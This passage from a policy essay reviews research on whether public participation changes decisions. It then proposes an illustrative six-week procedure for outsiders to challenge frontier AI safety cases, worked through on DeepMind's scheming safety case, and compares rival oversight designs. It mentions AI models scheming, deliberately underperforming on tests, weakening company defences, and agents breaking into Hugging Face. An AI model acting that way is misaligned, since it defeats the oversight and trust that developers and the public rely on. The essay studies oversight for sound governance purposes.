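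They then tested three groups of explanations together. Features of the municipality, such as its income, population and experience of public participation, had no effect. The design of the exercise had some effect. Authorities implemented more proposals from exercises with features such as trained facilitators and good information, and from participatory budgeting, in which residents help to allocate public money. The strongest predictors were features of the proposal: its cost, how far it challenged existing policy, and how much support it had inside the municipality.

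Challenges seem to have changed decisions when the change was easy to make or insiders already supported it. This explanation fits the table better than most of the others. Adding a principle about disability or clarifying a threshold was easy for Anthropic. Challengers who wanted larger changes often had allies among insiders. Some statisticians already favoured looser AIDS trials, Oak Ridge researchers had doubts about the reactor limits, and the Environment Agency's own draft plan recommended looking for places to store floodwater. Shutting 20 reactors would have been very expensive, and the regulator opposed it. The Cumbrian case is an exception, because a trial without fences need not have cost much more.

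### What the pooled studies found

*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) has the largest collection of cases, all concerning American environmental decisions. It started with more than 1,800 case studies and kept 239, most of them about a single site or area. Researchers coded over 100 features of each case from the published account. They could judge the quality of the outcome in 172 cases, and 117 of these (68%) scored high. Participants supplied new information in 49 of the 58 cases that could be scored for this, and helped with technical analysis in 44 of 70. Negotiations and mediations did best, with 38 of 47 scoring high, compared with about half of the public meetings.

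A case could score high without a changed decision if participants contributed an idea or thought the result was better than the likely alternative. Beierle also cites research showing that agencies often fail to carry out what participants agree on. One analyst of Great Lakes planning concluded that the participatory process had very little to do with what the authorities did next.

Expertise did not guarantee results either. Beierle scored the technical knowledge and information available to participants, and this score correlated only weakly (0.22) with the quality of the outcome. Some well-informed participants achieved little because the process gave them hardly any say. By contrast, citizens at Fernald, a former nuclear weapons plant in Ohio, had both expert help and a real part in planning the clean-up. The US energy department credited them with a plan that saved more than $2 billion,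 and this result would probably put the case at level 3.

In 2008 the US National Research Council reviewed Beierle's later work alongside experiments and other comparisons. *The Effects of Public Participation*, a chapter of that review, concludes that participation on average improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions but sometimes makes matters worse. The evidence on longer-term effects was limited and mixed. In a study of 14 environmental rules, 152 participants rated negotiated rules above conventional ones on 13 of 15 measures, but both kinds drew lawsuits equally often. Much of the evidence came from such ratings, and people who like a process may also rate its results highly.

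CIT-PART, a European research project, examined how 12 governments and other bodies dealt with xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs, tissues or cells into people. Studying a single technology made the cases easier to compare. *Decision-making on Complex and Sensitive Issues* (Lang and Griessler, 2013) reports that only Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland held full citizens' exercises, and that the researchers could not establish that any of these exercises had directly affected policy. CORDIS's *Participatory technology assessment*, the EU's summary of the project, states more strongly that public involvement had no impact.

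The policies give little sign that the citizens' exercises had an effect. The Netherlands held an exercise and Sweden did not, but both adopted a formal or informal moratorium on clinical research. Switzerland held one and Britain did not, but both permitted research under certain conditions. The Swiss exercise may have had some indirect influence. The organisation behind it worked for parliament, and its representative said members had often referred to its paper while making the law.

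Researchers also disagree about what counts as influence. Jacquet and Van der Does (2020), in *Deliberation and Policy-Making*, found that studies of citizens' panels define it in three ways: the decision matches the panel's recommendations, policymakers considered the recommendations, or the panel led to structural change. NASA's choice of asteroid mission meets the first definition, but a match alone is weak evidence that a panel influenced the decision. More recent work has not settled the question. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (2025) reviewed 121 articles on climate and energy panels and still found gaps in the research on their effects.

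### A fair process and an effective one

In 2000, Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed nine criteria for judging public participation. Five concern whether the wider public would accept the process: representative participants, independence, early involvement, genuine influence on policy, and transparency. The other four are access to resources, a clearly defined task, a structured way of reaching decisions, and cost-effectiveness. Because influence is one criterion of nine, a process can meet most of the criteria without changing a decision.

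The NASA forums had diverse participants, a clear task and trained facilitators, but no traceable effect. The AIDS activists would score poorly on representativeness and early involvement, yet they reached level 3.

Making a process more effective may make it less representative. *Practice*, another chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, notes that the more intensive processes in Beierle's collection tended to have better results but also to include a narrower range of people.

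A fair process has value even when it doesn't change the decision, because it may help people accept a decision they dislike. But a sponsor can also gain acceptance without giving the public much influence. In an experiment that the National Academies describe, 378 people read the same information about the risks and benefits of a nuclear generator that NASA planned to use in space. Some read that experts had planned the mission, and others that public participation had counted as much as expert knowledge. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. An AI developer might likewise win support by announcing a consultation, even if it ignored the answers.

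This could backfire if people learned that the developer had ignored them. The Living Library's *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* summarises a Belgian survey experiment with 3,102 people. Compared with an ordinary decision by elected representatives, a citizens' panel tended to raise political support when the government fully adopted its recommendations and lower it otherwise.

### How challenges fail

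Some failures are deliberate. The 2008 review found that agencies had sometimes used participation "to divert the energy of the public away from engaging in dissent", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*. Others happen even when the organisers mean well. The main kinds, each with a case that shows it, are:

- Consultation after the decision: in the xenotransplantation study, politicians sometimes decided before the citizens' exercise had finished.
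- A question that excludes the main objection: the German assessment of herbicide-resistant crops left out other ways of controlling weeds.
- Selective adoption: Spanish authorities favoured proposals that were cheap and close to their existing policies. They may have had good reasons in individual cases, but a council that does this consistently can look responsive while changing very little.
- Capture of challengers: the AIDS activists who joined research committees grew apart from the rest of their movement. They are an imperfect example, because they went on criticising the researchers.
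- Domination by the well-resourced: scientists and industry had a very strong influence on xenotransplantation policy, while animal welfare groups struggled to take part. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which took part in the reactor hearings, cites studies that found a similar advantage for businesses and organised interests in American rulemaking.
- Delay without new knowledge: the Swedish government took more than two years to approve the repository after the regulator had published its reviews of the new canister evidence. The campaigners may not have caused that part of the delay.
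- Publication that invites no reply: DeepMind published its safety case and outside reviewers published their objections, but the company does not appear to have answered them.

### Famous cases and missing ones

The cases in the table are not a random sample. The Cumbrian farmers became famous because the scientists were wrong. A dispute in which the officials were right and the farmers were mistaken would probably have attracted much less attention. The pooled studies have a related problem. The National Academies warn that people who favour participation may be more likely to study it. Beierle thinks this matters less for his collection, because many of his sources compared successes with failures and few of them defined success as a better decision.

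Among the AI cases, the scale favours companies that publish. Anthropic accounts for three of the four scores of 2, partly because it publishes risk reports and explains changes to its framework.

The table is also too small to rank the explanations by how much each contributes. Eight conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, but the table has only 19 rows, several of them about the same two companies. The cases can still show that a condition is not always necessary, as Ryedale does for a formal link to the decider, or that it is not enough by itself, as NASA does for good timing.

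It is even harder to tell whether a challenge changed a decision or the decider already planned to make it. The NASA forums had this problem, and if inside support largely determines which proposals succeed, many other successful challengers may have asked for changes that insiders would have made anyway. The Spanish researchers reduced the selection problem by following large numbers of ordinary proposals, including rejected ones. But when a council paved a road that residents had asked for, the researchers still could not tell from their data whether the council would have paved it anyway.

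## How a public challenge to a frontier AI safety case could work

No AI developer has yet faced a procedure that gives outsiders time to study its safety argument, a chance to object before release and a right to a reply. Such a procedure could combine parts of the earlier cases. The version below is an illustration that nobody has tried, and its timetable and costs are invented.

### A six-week procedure

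The procedure needs a host that neither the developer nor its critics control, such as a regulator, a court or a body like the Danish Board of Technology. The procedure starts six weeks before the developer plans to release a model or deploy it widely among its own staff.

| When | What happens | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The developer publishes its safety case, and an outside reader of the full text attests to what kind of information each redaction hides and whether it affects the argument | METR's reviews |
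| Day 0 | The host admits three funded challengers, and anyone else may file at their own expense | Sweden's nuclear waste fund |
| Day 21 | Challengers file their defeaters on a fixed form | The written questions in the reactor hearing |
| Day 31 | The developer replies to each one with reasons | The safeguards committee's sworn answers |
| Day 42 | An independent technical panel rules on each point | Sweden's environmental court |
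| After the decision | The host publishes what changed and who or what prompted it | METR's lists of differences |
| Once a year | A citizens' panel says which harms count as severe and how much risk is acceptable | The Danish consensus conferences |

A levy on developers would pay the three challengers until the host closes the record, avoiding the time limit that troubled Sweden's critics. The host would choose challengers by which part of the argument they can test, and reserve one of the three places for people who would work or live with the system.

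The form has five entries: the claim being challenged, the objection, the evidence for the objection, what would answer it, and what should happen if nobody can answer it. The table of defeaters in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* is a good model because it links each objection to a particular claim and records how serious the objection is. The host would merge duplicates and pass on no more than 30 objections.

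For each objection, the developer can change something, dispute the point with reasons, show the panel confidential evidence, or accept the remaining risk and explain why it is tolerable. If the developer doesn't reply, the objection stands. Accepting the remaining risk needs the most care. DeepMind listed some defeaters to its own scheming safety case and expected the case to hold anyway, but Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor said why it was acceptable.

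A developer could also have an AI system write all the replies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component* warns that such documents can look coherent when nobody at the company understands them. It proposes that the decision-maker sign a statement of what they do and don't understand. It also proposes that they show they can explain the argument, use it to reason and make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers drafted tests of these abilities but had not tried them.

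The technical panel marks each objection as answered, upheld or open, and publishes any dissent. Unless the law requires otherwise, the developer, not the panel, decides whether to release the model. If the developer releases it despite an upheld objection, it has to explain why publicly.

The cost depends mostly on specialists' time. Suppose a specialist costs $20,000 a month. Three challengers who each spend four person-months, as the DeepMind reviewers did, would cost $240,000. Five panel members working for three weeks would cost about $70,000, three staff at the host body about $80,000 over the six weeks, and the developer's replies perhaps another $80,000. The total is roughly $470,000 per challenge. Four challenges a year, plus $300,000 for the citizens' panel, would cost about $2.2 million, which is less than 0.5 per cent of revenue for the smallest company subject to SB 53's heaviest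 duties.

### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind's scheming safety case is a good test of the procedure because its main claim contains an undefined term. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming. It gave examples of such harm, including persuasion and cyberattacks, but did not say how much harm counts as severe.

DeepMind had discussed the term "severe harm" a month earlier in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which describes it as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The paper excludes any harm that happens regularly. For instance, one crash by a self-driving car would not count, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. A catastrophe that permanently destroyed humanity would obviously count. DeepMind wrote that deciding the cases in between was "the purview of society" rather than its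 own.

Barrett and colleagues replied that until society agrees on a threshold, DeepMind has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. To proceed, they defined the harm themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This was a sensible stopgap, but six specialists have no more authority than DeepMind to set the threshold for everyone else.

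Others have set different thresholds. SB 53 starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill to Congress with a similar threshold, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent and foreseeable danger of causing over $1 billion in damage or leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. Buhl and colleagues used 1,000 deaths in their sample argument.

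The financial thresholds in these definitions are nearly the same, but the death thresholds vary twentyfold. If the financial loss and the deaths in a definition are meant to be equally bad, then a threshold of $1 billion or 50 deaths implies $20 million per life, while $1 billion or 1,000 deaths implies $1 million. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics of Anthropic's draft complained that it let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". Any threshold involves a judgement of this kind, so the complaint is strongest as an objection to who makes that judgement.

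### DeepMind's case under the procedure

Most of the reviewers' objections would go to the technical panel, but some would not:

| Dispute | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Does "internal deployment" mean DeepMind or all of Google? | DeepMind, which simply has to answer |
| Could Gemini have done badly on the tests deliberately? | Technical panel |
| Could an AI cause severe harm without exceptional stealth? | Technical panel, using the citizens' threshold |
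| How many deaths, or how much damage, make a harm severe? | Citizens' panel |
| What yearly chance of such a harm is acceptable? | Citizens' panel |
| Should the safety case also cover ordinary mistakes and human misuse? | Citizens say which harms matter to them, and the technical panel says which are plausible |

The question about deployment can be answered without a panel, but the answer greatly affects how rigorous the safety case has to be. Barrett and colleagues judged the required rigor using a method from the car industry, which considers how bad a failure would be, how often the system is in a position to cause one, and how well people could control it. If staff across Google could use Gemini on Search or Android, it would often be in a position to cause a failure. The reviewers also thought an unreliable model could cause severe harm by accident, even if it wasn't scheming.

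A challenger might fill in the form for the stealth objection like this:

- Claim: an AI under ordinary oversight needs the stealth of the most skilled people to cause severe harm.
- Objection: one bad change to an important system can cause severe harm with nothing hidden.
- Evidence: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.
- What would answer it: proof that Gemini cannot alter such systems, or that engineers release every change in stages and can reverse it.
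- If it stands: DeepMind keeps Gemini away from those systems.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on the citizens' threshold for a severe loss. The CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, so it counts as severe if the threshold is $1 billion. At $100 billion, it would probably no longer be a counterexample. At $400 million, Knight Capital's loss would count too. The citizens' panel therefore has to come first, or the technical panel has to rule separately on each plausible threshold.

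Suppose the citizens choose $1 billion, the panel upholds the objection, and DeepMind then limits Gemini to tools that cannot send code to Google's main products without a staged release. The host would record the old plan, the new plan and DeepMind's stated reason. If DeepMind credited the objection for the change, the challenge would reach level 3, because it would have changed how the company used the model.

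The citizens would need more than a list of numbers to choose from. They might reject DeepMind's reasoning about car crashes, since people can reasonably mind a new cause of death even when an old one is common. NASA helped write the briefings for its own forums, so here the challengers should write half the briefing material.

Citizens might also set a limit that nobody can show a model meets. To be 95% confident from testing alone that something goes wrong less than once in ten million attempts, a developer would need about 30 million independent attempts without a failure. DeepMind gave no probability for its main claim. The technical panel would have to tell the citizens when the available evidence can't show that a model meets their limit. The citizens could then relax the limit or conclude that the developer isn't ready, and either answer would be legitimate.

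### Speed and secrecy

An AI developer may replace a model within months, whereas a nuclear repository takes decades to build. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks". It proposes in-depth reviews at intervals for slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest.

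A public challenge could be divided the same way. Once a year, challengers would examine the parts of the argument that carry over from model to model, including the list of dangers and the arrangements for human oversight. For each release, they would examine only what had changed. That might shorten the challenge for each release from six weeks to two, but the developer would declare which parts were unchanged. Anthropic treated Opus 4.6 as similar enough to Opus 4.5, but METR disagreed.

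Secrecy is harder to deal with. Barrett and colleagues accept that some evidence has to stay confidential for security or commercial reasons. They want developers to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers, who in this procedure would be the technical panel. Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections, such as showing the most sensitive material to only some of the reviewers, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

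The drawback is that challengers can't respond to evidence they haven't seen. A panel might reject a good objection because of a confidential test with a flaw that only the challenger would have noticed. The panel could ask the challenger general questions about tests of that kind, but this is a poor substitute for letting them read the test itself.

Publishing an objection can also be dangerous. If a challenger finds a reliable way past a filter on biological weapons, publishing it on day 21 would help people trying to make them. The host could keep such filings sealed until the developer fixes the fault, for up to 90 days. But a developer that was slow to fix the fault could keep an embarrassing objection sealed for the full 90 days, so the host should at least announce that the objection exists and how serious it is.

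### Internal use, future models and scarce reviewers

A model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. MIRI, a research institute that warns against superintelligence, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, its commentary on a Senate bill, that without a disclosure requirement, the government cannot know what abilities companies are creating in their models before release. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate for more examination of models before internal and external use.

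That is why the six weeks start before wide internal use as well as before release. Outsiders can see a public launch but not the day when a thousand engineers start using a new model, so the rule would depend on the company's honesty, on whistleblowers, or on inspectors inside the building. The rule would also apply too late to prevent accidents during early testing, which is when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

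Safety arguments often cover models that don't exist yet. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind sets its warning thresholds so that if one model stays below them, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. The reviewers also describe a slower danger, in which today's model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. Today's model could weaken them through sabotage, or just because employees come to rely on it too much.

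Barrett and colleagues want each safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. A challenger could then dispute these conditions without predicting the next model. But the conditions only work if someone can detect when they have been met, and Anthropic's most concrete tests had already stopped registering gains in ability by August.

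Finally, the procedure needs people who can judge the answers, and some of the methods they would use don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, found that the blueprint's evaluations of severe risks and its outside audits relied on methodologies nobody had yet developed. People also disagree about who counts as independent. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

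A panel could recruit engineers from aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and pair them with machine learning specialists. This would widen the pool and make it less dependent on one movement. The engineers would need training, since experience helped in the DeepMind review.

### Four rival designs

The leading alternative is confidential auditing. Brundage and colleagues define it as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's word, and they recommend that the most advanced developers reach it soon. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

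The auditing proposal covers much more than a single safety case. Auditors would assess the whole company instead of one model, examining misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction. To protect their independence, they would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing jobs. Companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would oversee the auditors. METR staff are among the paper's many authors, so some of its supporters work for organisations that might do the auditing, but the proposed safeguards would also constrain those organisations.

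Auditing is also the design closest to adoption. The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A proposed California law, the Assure Act, would place outside auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Details such as how auditors are paid will matter. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, whereas Brundage and colleagues want people to urgently explore other ways of paying them.

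An auditor can find the kind of internal mistake that METR found and that a public challenger would almost certainly miss. But the public would usually see only a summary or a redacted report. Auditors would check a company against its own policies, the law and industry practice, so nobody would ask citizens whether those standards allow too much risk.

Unlike an auditor, a licensing regulator could refuse permission. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. The Atomic Energy Commission also had licensing power, but it kept issuing licences while its own researchers doubted the reactor cooling rules. Licensing depends on the regulator's willingness to refuse, which is one reason to give outsiders a formal way to object.

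The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government further powers inside the companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and the draft text on 2 December. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators based in each company would test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require specified levels of human oversight.

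This is the best of the four designs for internal use, because on-site inspectors can see things that outsiders cannot. Its biggest problem is that most measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for years might also come to share their assumptions, as critics feared would happen to the AIDS activists. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises strong government oversight and due process but does not mention a right for outsiders to file objections.

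Congress may not pass either bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The Hugging Face break-in came a month later and may have changed what is politically possible.

The fourth design relies on courts and politics. In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue that people need ways to oppose a company's decisions as well as chances to deliberate about them. They list three conditions: groups must be able to organise, power must not be concentrated in one place, and the public needs information that the company doesn't control. When a company runs the consultation, it can leave awkward subjects off the agenda and decide which recommendations are feasible. They argue that the possibility of a challenge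 gives those in power a reason to stay responsive.

Cohen and Suzor's argument also applies to the six-week procedure. A fixed form and a deadline favour people who are comfortable with forms, and campaigners can spend effort on an official channel when they would have achieved more outside it. Cohen and Suzor give the example of activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars, a protest that no official process could accommodate. People who file a defeater should keep the right to sue or protest. But courts are too slow to be the only remedy, and a lawsuit requires a legal wrong, which a weak safety argument may not be.

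| Design | Who reads confidential evidence | Who can raise an objection | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week public challenge | Technical panel | Anyone | Only the developer, unless a law adds a power |
| Confidential auditing | Auditors | Auditors | The company, or a regulator that acts on the report |
| Licensing regulator | Regulator and its testers | Regulator and its testers | Regulator |
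| Government evaluators in companies | Evaluators | Evaluators | Commerce Secretary |
| Courts and politics | The parties, if a judge orders it | Anyone with a legal claim or a following | Judge or legislature |

The public challenge would work best attached to one of the other designs. Auditors or government evaluators could attest to the redactions and check the developer's factual replies, and a regulator could treat an upheld objection as grounds to refuse a licence. By itself, the challenge might well achieve no more than the existing AI challenges.

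### Would it slow safety work or reward the loudest?

The person best able to answer a good objection is often the one who would otherwise be fixing the fault. At four person-months for 30 objections, each reply would take nearly three working days, and probably longer if it required a new experiment. Safety staff who spend a month defending the last model lose that time for work on the next one. Delaying the new model can also be dangerous if it has better safeguards than the one people are already using.

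These burdens are a good reason not to run the full procedure for every release. It makes more sense when a developer first claims that a more dangerous class of model is safe, or changes an argument on which several models depend. Developers can evidently tolerate a six-week delay, since Anthropic announced one at least that long in November without any such procedure.

A challenge procedure may make developers less willing to publish. Barrett and colleagues worried that their criticism could discourage developers from sharing safety cases at all. DeepMind didn't have to publish its argument, and a rival that published nothing faced no comparable review. A voluntary procedure would therefore penalise developers that publish. Making it compulsory for every large developer would remove that penalty within one country, but developers elsewhere could proceed without the delay.

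The procedure could also favour challengers with the most money or the most objections. A wealthy campaign can hire specialists, a competitor can secretly pay for objections to a rival's model, and anyone can use an AI system to write a thousand plausible defeaters overnight. The host could require filers to disclose their funding, ignore the number of signatures and rank objections by how much of the safety case would fail if they were correct. But ranking gives the host considerable power. The board in the reactor hearing allowed only 18 of the intervenors' 86 written questions, and a host that wanted to avoid conflict could drop the most awkward objections. The host should publish every objection that is safe to publish, including those it did not pass on, with a reason for each refusal.

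The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited by Feakins and colleagues, has a more basic objection to relying on safety cases. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A public contest could add to this problem, because a company that expects an attack may write defensively and stop admitting doubts. The procedure is meant to reward candour by letting a developer accept an objection without losing the whole case, but lawyers might still advise against doing so. A developer could find out by running a small trial after a release. It would put one published safety case through the procedure, without giving challengers the power to delay anything, and count the hours its safety staff spent on replies and the faults they fixed as a result.
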